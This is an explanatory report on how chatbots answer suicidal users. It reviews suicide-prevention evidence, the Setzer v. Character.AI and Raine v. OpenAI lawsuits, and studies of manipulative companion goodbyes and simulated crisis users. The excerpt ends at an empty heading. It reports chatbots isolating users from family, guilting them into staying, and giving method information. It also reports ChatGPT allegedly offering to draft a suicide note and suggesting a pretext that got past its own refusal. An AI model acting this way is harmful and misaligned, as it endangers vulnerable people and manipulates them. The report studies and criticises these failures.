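# How chatbots respond to suicidal users: invitations to return, method information, suicide notes and the safeguards against them

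## What a suicidal person needs from a reply, and three ways a chatbot can fail

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, or find a line in another country at findahelpline.com.

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with many tasks, including homework and cooking. Companies market companion chatbots, such as those of Character.AI and Replika, as a friend, partner or character to form a relationship with. People confide in both kinds, sometimes about thoughts of suicide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Chatbots usually reply with sympathy and a helpline number, but lawsuits and published tests describe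 replies that drew the user back to the chatbot, gave information about suicide methods or helped write a suicide note.

Companies have no common standard for these conversations, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Saltz and Leibowicz write that each laboratory develops its safeguards largely alone because legal and competitive worries discourage sharing, and clinicians and engineers often lack a shared vocabulary. They wrote the primer for a workshop that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, and they decline to rank the companies. They do compare the chatbots' behaviour with clinical practice, which is the natural place to look for a standard because helplines and hospitals had decades of experience with suicidal people before chatbots existed.

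### From thought to preparation

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or the intent to act. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead, and active when they think of killing themselves. A plan adds details to these thoughts, and intent is the resolve to carry the plan out. Preparation begins when the person does something towards it, which for clinicians includes writing a suicide note or giving away possessions. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used set of interview questions, distinguishes between these because they call for different degrees of urgency. The more of a plan a person has in place, the greater the danger may be.

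People can move between these states quickly and in no set order. *Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* (2024) describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide answered short questions on their phones four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, and the ratings followed no steady trend. However, according to research cited in *Expanding the Measurement of Suicidal Desire* (2026), the desire to die predicts much of the change in intent over the next few hours, while intent does not seem to predict later desire. A user who starts a conversation about low mood in the evening may therefore be talking about suicidal intent by midnight.

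Most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 phone studies, points out that an attempt also requires a capability to act, which includes a lowered fear of death, and that this too can change from day to day. Nobody can predict well who will act. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that the best predictor is a past attempt or past self-harm, which most chatbots have no way of looking up. A helper therefore cannot wait to be sure that someone will attempt suicide, and the advice to helpers reflects this.

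### What prevention asks of a helper

The 988 Lifeline, the American crisis service, teaches the public five steps through its BeThe1To campaign: ask, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found no significant harm from asking people about suicide, though many fear that asking will plant the idea. BeThe1To's *How and Why the 5 Steps Can Help* accordingly recommends asking explicitly, and warns against promising to keep the answer secret. Asking matters because many signals are indirect. A person may speak only of being a burden or of not belonging anywhere, the two beliefs that the interpersonal theory of suicide treats as the sources of suicidal desire.

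Listening comes next. A skilled clinician accepts that the pain is real but still questions the conclusion the patient draws from it. BeThe1To cites a study of calls to the American lifeline. Callers were more likely to end the call less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful when the counsellor had taken a particular training course. The study linked the improvement to listening without judgement, exploring the caller's own reasons for living and building a network of support.

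A suicidal person also needs distance from the means. If intent can rise and fall within hours, an obstacle that delays an attempt by a few hours may outlast it. According to BeThe1To, research shows that people who lose access to one method often do not switch to another. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies and concluded that several ways of restricting access work. However, they rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and the size of the benefit varied considerably between approaches.

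A safety plan is a short document that the person and the helper write together. It lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to be with, people and services to call, and steps to keep the means out of reach. The evidence for these plans is fairly good for adults. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that patients who received a plan had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those in the comparison groups, or one fewer person with suicidal behaviour for every 16 who received a plan. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, so a plan seems to help people get through the thoughts without acting on them. The evidence is much weaker for young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) could pool only five studies, all with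 a moderate to high risk of bias, and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. A chatbot that helped a 15-year-old write a safety plan and did nothing else would be relying on a measure that nobody has shown to work alone at that age.

In both of the main theories that BeThe1To draws on, connection to other people protects against suicide. *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (AJMC, 2026) reports a study by Patel, Liu and Jena, who used earlier trends to project suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 after the lifeline's three-digit number opened in July 2022. By the end of 2024, 35,529 people in this age group had died by suicide, compared with a projected 39,901. Deaths were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% below in the ten where they rose least. England, which made no such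 change, saw no similar fall. The researchers caution that other things changed in the same years and that their design cannot prove cause. How a referral is made also matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one helper brings in the next directly, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

Follow-up can be as small as a phone call or a postcard. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* summarises a study of 1,640 emergency patients at five American veterans' hospitals. Patients who received a safety plan and telephone follow-up were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than those who received usual care, and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient appointment. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may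 explain some of the result. Quinlivan et al. (2025), in an overview of 23 reviews, found that brief personal contact with safety planning and follow-up had the most consistent link with fewer attempts. Results were mixed for contact that was only remote, which is the only kind a chatbot can offer.

### The three failures

An invitation to return is a reply that draws a suicidal user back to the chatbot when a helper would be involving other people. It may ask the user to come back soon, present the chatbot as the only one who understands, or discourage the user from telling a parent. This undermines the user's connection with other people, and over weeks it can feed emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, duties or other help.

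Inviting a suicidal person to keep talking can be part of a good reply. Four licensed mental health professionals drew up five safe behaviours for a study by Santos and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe: acknowledging the risk, showing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a resource and inviting them to keep talking. A chatbot that gives a phone number and ends the chat may leave someone alone at a bad moment. But a reply that keeps the person talking fails if the conversation doesn't lead them towards other people.

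Method information is anything that would help a person choose or carry out a way of dying. Means restriction tries to prevent suicide by adding time and effort to an attempt, and method information removes them. The studies of means restriction measured physical access, so applying their findings to knowledge is an inference, though a small one. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on the three-step theory of suicide. In that theory, pain and hopelessness produce the desire to die, the desire intensifies when pain exceeds connectedness, and an attempt becomes possible once the person has the capability. Part of that capability is practical, which includes knowing how.

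A chatbot that drafts a suicide note helps the user prepare for suicide and ignores one of the clearest warning signs. A friend who received such a request would set the note aside and ask about suicide. Asking is the first step of prevention, and a chatbot that edits the note instead skips that step and therefore all the later ones. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT failed their son in all three ways.

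### Where a reply comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to come next. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, then adjust it with examples and ratings until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. In a conversation, it works from the text the app passes to it: the company's standing instructions, the messages so far, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions.

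The company may place classifiers around the model. These are separate models that read messages or replies and flag those that show risk or break a rule. A flag has no effect unless the system is set up to act on it. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's account of company policies in February 2026, Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources, while Google's policy is for Gemini to redirect users to such resources without continuing the conversation. Meta supplies a classifier to outside developers, who can choose whether to use it to block replies.

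Another layer is the app, whose designers decide how prominent a helpline button is, whether the bot ends its replies with a question, and what it stores in memory. Memory can help a chatbot track someone's progress, but it can also deepen a pseudo-relationship or carry a distorted belief from one session to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz note that product teams may have targets, such as keeping a conversation going, that conflict with a user's safety. Company policy governs all these layers and sets the rules for automated checks and human reviewers. The same bad reply can therefore come from the model's training, a classifier that missed the danger, a design that rewards long sessions, or a missing rule.

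When a chatbot goes along with a user in crisis, much of the reason is the ratings used to train it. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. People like agreement, so this training rewards it, which leads to what researchers call sycophancy. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) cites findings that users prefer and trust flattering, affirming replies, and that such replies leave them surer of their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with others. A good listener would do nearly the opposite for someone who believes their family would be better off without them.

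Training to complete tasks is a second reason a chatbot can give a dangerous reply. A request for a suicide note resembles an ordinary writing task, and a question about methods resembles a factual question. Models are trained extensively to respond promptly to both. Unless training or a classifier has marked these requests as different, the model may write the note or describe the method as if that were helpful.

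Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots make matters worse. They took 18 reported cases of harm, three involving suicide and the rest involving psychosis, addiction and other conditions, and turned them into 2,160 scenarios in which the user gets worse in stages. Across four models, 37% of the rated replies counted as worsening the situation and 53% as improving it. The 37% figure is probably rough, because another language model rated the replies without seeing the earlier conversation, and the scenarios were based on cases that had already gone wrong.

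### What the evidence cannot settle

Suicide has many causes, and a conversation with a chatbot is at most one of them. The public record makes it hard to judge how much a conversation contributed. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of suicide, psychosis and other crises. Of the 61 reports whose evidence they could classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. They conclude that such reports cannot establish causality. These reports also cannot show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely. A chat log is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but poor evidence of the rest of the person's life, and the public excerpts have usually come through lawyers for the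 family or the company.

Surveys reach users who never appear in the news, and their findings are mixed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts and 14.7% said that one had encouraged self-harm. Younger respondents reported this more often. These are self-reports that can't be checked against the conversations, but the numbers would be far too high even if half of these teenagers had misread what the chatbot wrote.

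In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Benefits were widespread among people with and without suicidal thoughts. Most participants were already in clinical care, so the chatbot was seldom a substitute for a therapist they could not get. Their most common reason for using it was that they did not want to burden other people. This makes the benefit harder to interpret, because feeling like a burden contributes to suicidal desire. A chatbot gives such a person somewhere to speak, but it also lets them go on believing that no human would want to listen. Everyone in the sample had chosen to use AI for support, so the results probably overstate the benefits. Participants with suicidal ideation in the past year reported more reliance on the chatbot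 and more replies that facilitated harm. Participants ranked honesty above warmth, and the more serious their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to bring in outside help in a crisis.

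## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI: a companion chatbot that asks the user to come back

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the companion app Chai. His widow told the newspaper La Libre that he had turned to it in distress about climate change. She shared chat logs in which Eliza told him that he loved it more than his wife. The public account of the case comes from her and the excerpts the newspaper printed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His case is better documented because his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, the company whose chatbot he had been using.

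### Ten months with one character

Character.AI is an app for talking with "characters", which may imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals. Users can make their own by writing a name and a description. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

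Garcia's complaint gives the most detailed account of her son's use, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises it in its *Order* (2025). The court had to take her allegations as true at that stage, and no trial tested them. According to the complaint, Setzer downloaded the app on April 14, 2023. He tried several characters, including one that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but he talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and, the complaint alleges, sexual.

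Within a couple of months his parents noticed he was withdrawing. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and attributed his troubles to social media.

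Setzer told the character that he was thinking of suicide. According to Tech Policy Press, the lawsuit alleges that the character then kept returning to the subject and at one point asked whether he had a plan. A clinician would ask that too, but to decide how quickly to involve other people. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told her son that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help. She added that the app had no way to alert an adult.

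Some of the chatbot's replies did oppose suicide. The New York Times reported an exchange in which the character told Setzer not to talk that way and that it could not bear to lose him. In another exchange, quoted in the complaint, Setzer promised to keep living for the character, and the character asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. Crisis counsellors also look for a person's reasons for living, but here the reason was the chatbot itself, which was also encouraging him to distance himself from other people.

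On February 23, 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found the phone five days later and wrote to the character that he would come home to it. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would think if he came right away, and it urged him to. He died shortly afterwards.

"Come home" is an ordinary thing to write in a romantic role-play, so a classifier that checked only those last messages might not have flagged them. To detect the danger, a system had to read them together with what Setzer had disclosed earlier. It is impossible to tell from the record how much the replies contributed to his death. He also had a recent diagnosis, was doing badly at school and had just lost his phone. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers have read further statements he made in his last minutes, but that she has not because the company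 claims them as trade secrets.

Garcia filed the suit in October 2024. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing her, calls it the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The same day, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide lifeline when they mentioned self-harm, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. Over the next few months it added a separate model for under-18s and weekly activity reports for parents. The company said it cares deeply about its users' safety, according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer. In court, the company argued that the Constitution barred the suit.

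### How a companion product builds reliance

A companion chatbot can displace other people without ever arguing against them. Several product features, each harmless enough alone, can do it together.

A persona that claims to miss the user, or to be jealous or lonely, gives the user someone to look after. *Game of Thrones* characters do this through romance, but a "best friend" can do it too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), an openly speculative framework, lists high attachment anxiety, roughly a constant fear of being left, among the traits that could make a companion harmful. Human mannerisms make the character's neediness more believable. Garcia's complaint describes characters that stutter, display typing dots and insist, when asked, that they are real people.

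The character is also available at any hour, answers at once and will stay on the same subject for as long as the user wants. Friends sleep, go to work and sometimes need support themselves, so human friendships have pauses that a relationship with a chatbot lacks. The relationship also has no natural end, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists as another harmful trait.

When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, turning to someone else takes more effort. A user who has told a character about months of misery can carry on from there the next day, but would have to tell a school counsellor everything from the start. Notifications also reach the user outside the app, and one written in the character's voice makes it look as though the character has been thinking of the user and has decided to write.

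By this point, leaving the chatbot can feel like hurting someone. A user who stays out of guilt or worry has less time for other people, those relationships weaken, and the chatbot becomes the easiest company left. Setzer's months on the app fit this pattern, but they would also fit a different order of events, because depression makes many teenagers withdraw, and a withdrawn teenager may spend more time with a chatbot.

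This kind of attachment is common among users of companion chatbots. An earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder of the same surname) found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025).

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The last step, treating departure as a loss, is the easiest to measure because people say goodbye to chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said some form of goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot and 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, and a company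 that earns money from subscriptions or advertising gains if they stay.

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. For each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of Flourish's replies used one, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

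About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving (16%). In 13%, the character acted as though the user could not leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm. The rest ignored the user's goodbye.

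To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to go, they stayed for 42 seconds. All five tactics tested made people stay longer. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. Three quarters of the participants who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

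Guilt had no measurable effect, as the researchers expected after a single short chat. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Neither result is much evidence about someone who has talked to the same character every day for months, when guilt could matter a great deal. In a further experiment, people judged the replies. The begging and the restraint made them more inclined to quit the app and to hold the company liable, but the hint, the most effective tactic, did not. Complaints therefore won't reliably lead companies to remove the most effective replies.

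None of these users was suicidal. The app test used a simulated user making small talk, the experiments used adults recruited online, and the outcome was about a minute of extra chat. The results cannot show that a manipulative goodbye harms someone in crisis. Longer use is not clearly a sign of harm for such a person, because keeping a suicidal person talking can be good care. The test also could not show where the replies came from. A company may have designed them, or a model may have learned them from romantic fiction and from users who rewarded clingy characters. But they appeared after only four exchanges, so they are part of the apps' default behavior, and a user who says goodbye after disclosing suicidal thoughts may well get the same kind of reply.

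### Simulated users in crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Setzer's in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, created six simulated users: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each had a detailed history drawn from research on suicide in Singapore and came in two versions, one with suicidal ideation but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

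The companions were Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"). Four general-purpose chatbots went through the same conversations. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user or endorsing a plan, and seven protective ones. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful instances and the average number of times per conversation that the chatbot displaced human connection, the behaviour closest to an invitation to return.

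| Chatbot | Five or more harmful instances | Displacing human connection, ideation | Displacing human connection, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 2.42 | 2.70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 2.65 | 0.93 |
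| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The companions did badly on almost everything, and their conversations contained more harmful instances when users had a suicide plan. Replika averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation with users who had no plan and 18 with users who had one. The best friend companion went from 10.6 to 21.2. Companions made a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations at the ideation stage and 17.9% at the planning stage, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general-purpose chatbots. They still often responded warmly. This roughly matches Garcia's account of her son's experience, in which the chatbot was warm but did not refer him to help.

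General-purpose chatbots also drew users away from other people, Grok most of all. When the simulated widow spoke of no longer wanting to live, Grok told her that she could come back and talk at any hour of the night, and it made a point of not suggesting a doctor. GPT-5.5, otherwise one of the two safest products, drew users away from other people about as often as the Character.AI characters did at the ideation stage, but much less once the user had a plan. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore respond well to an open emergency but still encourage reliance in the weeks before it.

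One conversation also shows that a filter may achieve little. Character.AI's content filter did not activate until turn 18, after the user had described a suicide plan to the best-friend character for many turns. The conversation resumed as before at turn 19, and the user never received a crisis resource.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but Liao and colleagues report no human check of the labels that GPT-5.4 gave to individual replies. Because OpenAI made GPT-5.4, it may rate OpenAI's chatbot more leniently. It may also flag more harmful behaviour when a user speaks more openly, which would exaggerate the difference between the two stages. These problems are less likely to explain the gap in crisis referrals, because that label depends only on whether a reply points the user to help.

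### Speech or product

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including by courts. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's suit go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which American law protects as speech. Judge Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to such a model. Courthouse News reported that Conway had found that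 the models are not speech, but she left the question open.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE called the judge's analysis cursory and pointed out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, since a suit over a reader's death would almost certainly fail if a novelist had written the same dialogue. But a novelist is not replying to a particular reader who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, and no author chose the words that Setzer received.

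Conway's second ruling may matter more to other families. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but courts do not usually count words and ideas as products. Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, therefore let Garcia sue over the app's design, including the lack of age checks and the programming of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. By that reasoning, a reply that asks a boy to come home can support a product liability claim only if it results from a design meant to keep him on the app. Evidence like the farewell study, in which chatbots gave clinging replies by default, would help a plaintiff argue that it does. Conway also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing power and later rehired the founders, but dismissed the claim that the defendants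 had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

No higher court reviewed any of this. In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Garcia's was among them, and the parties did not disclose the terms.

### The ban for minors and the sale

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 before it settled. It announced the change on October 29, 2025, about two weeks after California enacted a law on companion chatbots, and said it would take effect by November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in steps. Phasing out the chats was sensible because losing a companion can itself be a shock. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its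 app.

The ban did not change how the characters replied, and adults and any teenager who got past the age check could still use them. Liao and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2026, more than six months after the ban. At the planning stage, all three Character.AI characters produced five or more harmful instances in every conversation with the 19-year-old man and the 68-year-old widow.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), released on December 2, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for the brand, apps and models. The investment firm Octave Advisors formed that company in November. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology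 and for certain legal claims.

The chat logs have been the most disputed part of the bankruptcy sale. Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general opposed the sale of user data, which by their count covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer, but those of adults will, including anything they told a character about wanting to die. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court is due to decide on the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

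## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: all three failures alleged in one record

Character.AI marketed its characters as companions, but people can also grow attached to a chatbot they use for schoolwork. Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. On August 26, 2025, they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Their lawyers include the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents Megan Garcia.

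Most of what is publicly known about the conversations comes from the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), which quotes the chat logs at length. The family's lawyers chose the excerpts, and OpenAI disputes the impression they give.

### From homework to the last night

In the autumn of 2024, Raine also asked ChatGPT about universities and the rules for new drivers. Then he began to write that he felt lonely and numb, and that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more but, according to the complaint, did not suggest that he see a mental health professional. Around this time he told it that he lived for his family. The table continues the complaint's account.

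| Period | What Raine disclosed or asked | Failure alleged | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to October 2024 | Schoolwork, driving rules | None | Had nothing to act on |
| Late autumn 2024 | Loneliness, numbness, a sense that life has no meaning | Invitation to return | No referral to a professional |
| December 2024 | The thought of suicide calms him | Invitation to return | Classifier flagged two or three messages a week |
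| January to mid-March 2025 | Questions about methods, signs of preparation | Method information | Crisis resources accompanied some replies |
| March 21 to 27 | Three suicide attempts | Method information, invitation to return | Crisis resources came before one harmful answer; ChatGPT suggested medical attention after one attempt |
| April 4 to 7 | A fourth attempt, then a detailed plan | Invitation to return | ChatGPT suggested medical attention; flags passed 20 a week |
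| April 10 to 11 | Worry that his parents would blame themselves, then questions about his preparations | Offer to help with a suicide note, method information | Classifier scored his last photograph at 0% for self-harm |

Some of the alleged replies do not fit neatly under any of the three failures. In early April, for instance, ChatGPT allegedly praised Raine's suicide plan as if it were a piece of writing. A clinician would have treated such a detailed plan as an emergency.

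By March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. The complaint alleges that the app's memory had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his main lifeline. Either could have triggered stricter treatment, but the family alleges that neither did.

### Replies that put ChatGPT ahead of his family

Raine once wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. On March 24, after his second attempt, it allegedly helped him hide an injury. He then tried to get his mother to notice it, but she did not react. ChatGPT told him that she was the one who should have been paying attention, and that it had seen him.

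Three days later he described a difficult talk with his mother. ChatGPT allegedly advised him not to confide in her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his preparations where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

The exchange is the strongest evidence for the family's claim that ChatGPT isolated him. A person who hopes to be stopped is ambivalent about dying, and a helper would use that ambivalence to bring in someone else at once. ChatGPT did offer to think through whom he might talk to in real life, but it presented this as one of two options, the other being to keep the matter between the two of them.

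The complaint blames these replies on the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, including its memory feature, its expressions of empathy, its tendency to agree with users and the offers to continue that ended many replies. None of these features required a romantic persona like the one Setzer talked to.

### Replies about methods

According to the complaint, ChatGPT began giving Raine method information in January 2025, and its answers became more specific as his questions did. Sometimes it added crisis resources. On March 21 it first resisted a question and referred him to help, then answered when he gave a harmless reason for asking. The family alleges that ChatGPT had suggested such a reason shortly before, which would mean it had shown him how to get past the safeguard.

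On March 10, before that exchange, he had asked whether ChatGPT considered him suicidal. It told him that he was describing suicidal ideation, and active ideation once he mentioned his preparations. ChatGPT could therefore identify his condition correctly, but it still answered his later questions. Hours after his first attempt, it allegedly gave him more method information while consoling him. On the last night, it allegedly assessed his preparations and offered to improve them, and in the same conversation it invited him to talk about why he was asking.

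He could have found some of this information elsewhere. Unlike a web page, though, ChatGPT answered his follow-up questions and commented on his preparations, and it did so with a record of his suicide attempt the week before.

That night, a few hours before Raine died, ChatGPT also mentioned a date in August that he had earlier given for his suicide. Suicidal intent can rise within hours, so a date months away gives little assurance that someone is safe that night.

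### The offer to help with a note

Raine had told ChatGPT on an earlier night that he was about to write a letter, a form of preparation for suicide. When he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, ChatGPT allegedly dismissed his duty to his family as a reason to stay alive and offered to help him write to them, though he had not asked for help with a letter in that message.

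In the autumn, Adam had named his family as what he lived for. When he later worried about his parents, a counsellor would have returned to that and asked whether he would tell a family member how bad things were. ChatGPT instead allegedly responded to his worry by offering to help him write a suicide note.

The date of the offer is uncertain. The complaint's introduction places it five days before Adam's death, but its detailed account says the early hours of April 10, about a day before. In Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, puts it hours before Adam died. The full transcripts should settle the date, which matters because an offer made on the last night would have come at a time of far greater danger.

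### What the counts can show

The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the 213 as mentions that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged. The complaint separately counts 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

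The count of 1,275 includes any mention of suicide ChatGPT made while urging Adam Raine to get help. If it had referred him to a suicide helpline 100 times and used the word twice each time, those referrals would account for 200 of the mentions. The count also combines expressions of sympathy, definitions and method information. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, which also raises the number. To judge ChatGPT's conduct, someone would have to sort its replies by what they encouraged him to do.

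The Washington Post began this analysis with account data from the family's lawyers. According to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the newspaper found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, but its figure includes suggestions to talk to trusted people, so both numbers may be correct.

The flags are better evidence because they show a change over time, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. But the classifier may have missed a lot. A news alert from the family's lawyers, also titled *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), puts his use in April at 300 chats a day, 17% of them containing self-harm language. That is about 50 a day, compared with about three flags a day. The lawyers may have counted ChatGPT's messages as well as his, and milder language than the classifier flags, but that may not explain the whole difference.

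The complaint presents the classifier's scores as real-time records, which would mean OpenAI's systems held evidence of a worsening crisis while Raine was alive. If the lawyers had instead run the saved messages through the same classifier after his death, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have known.

### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

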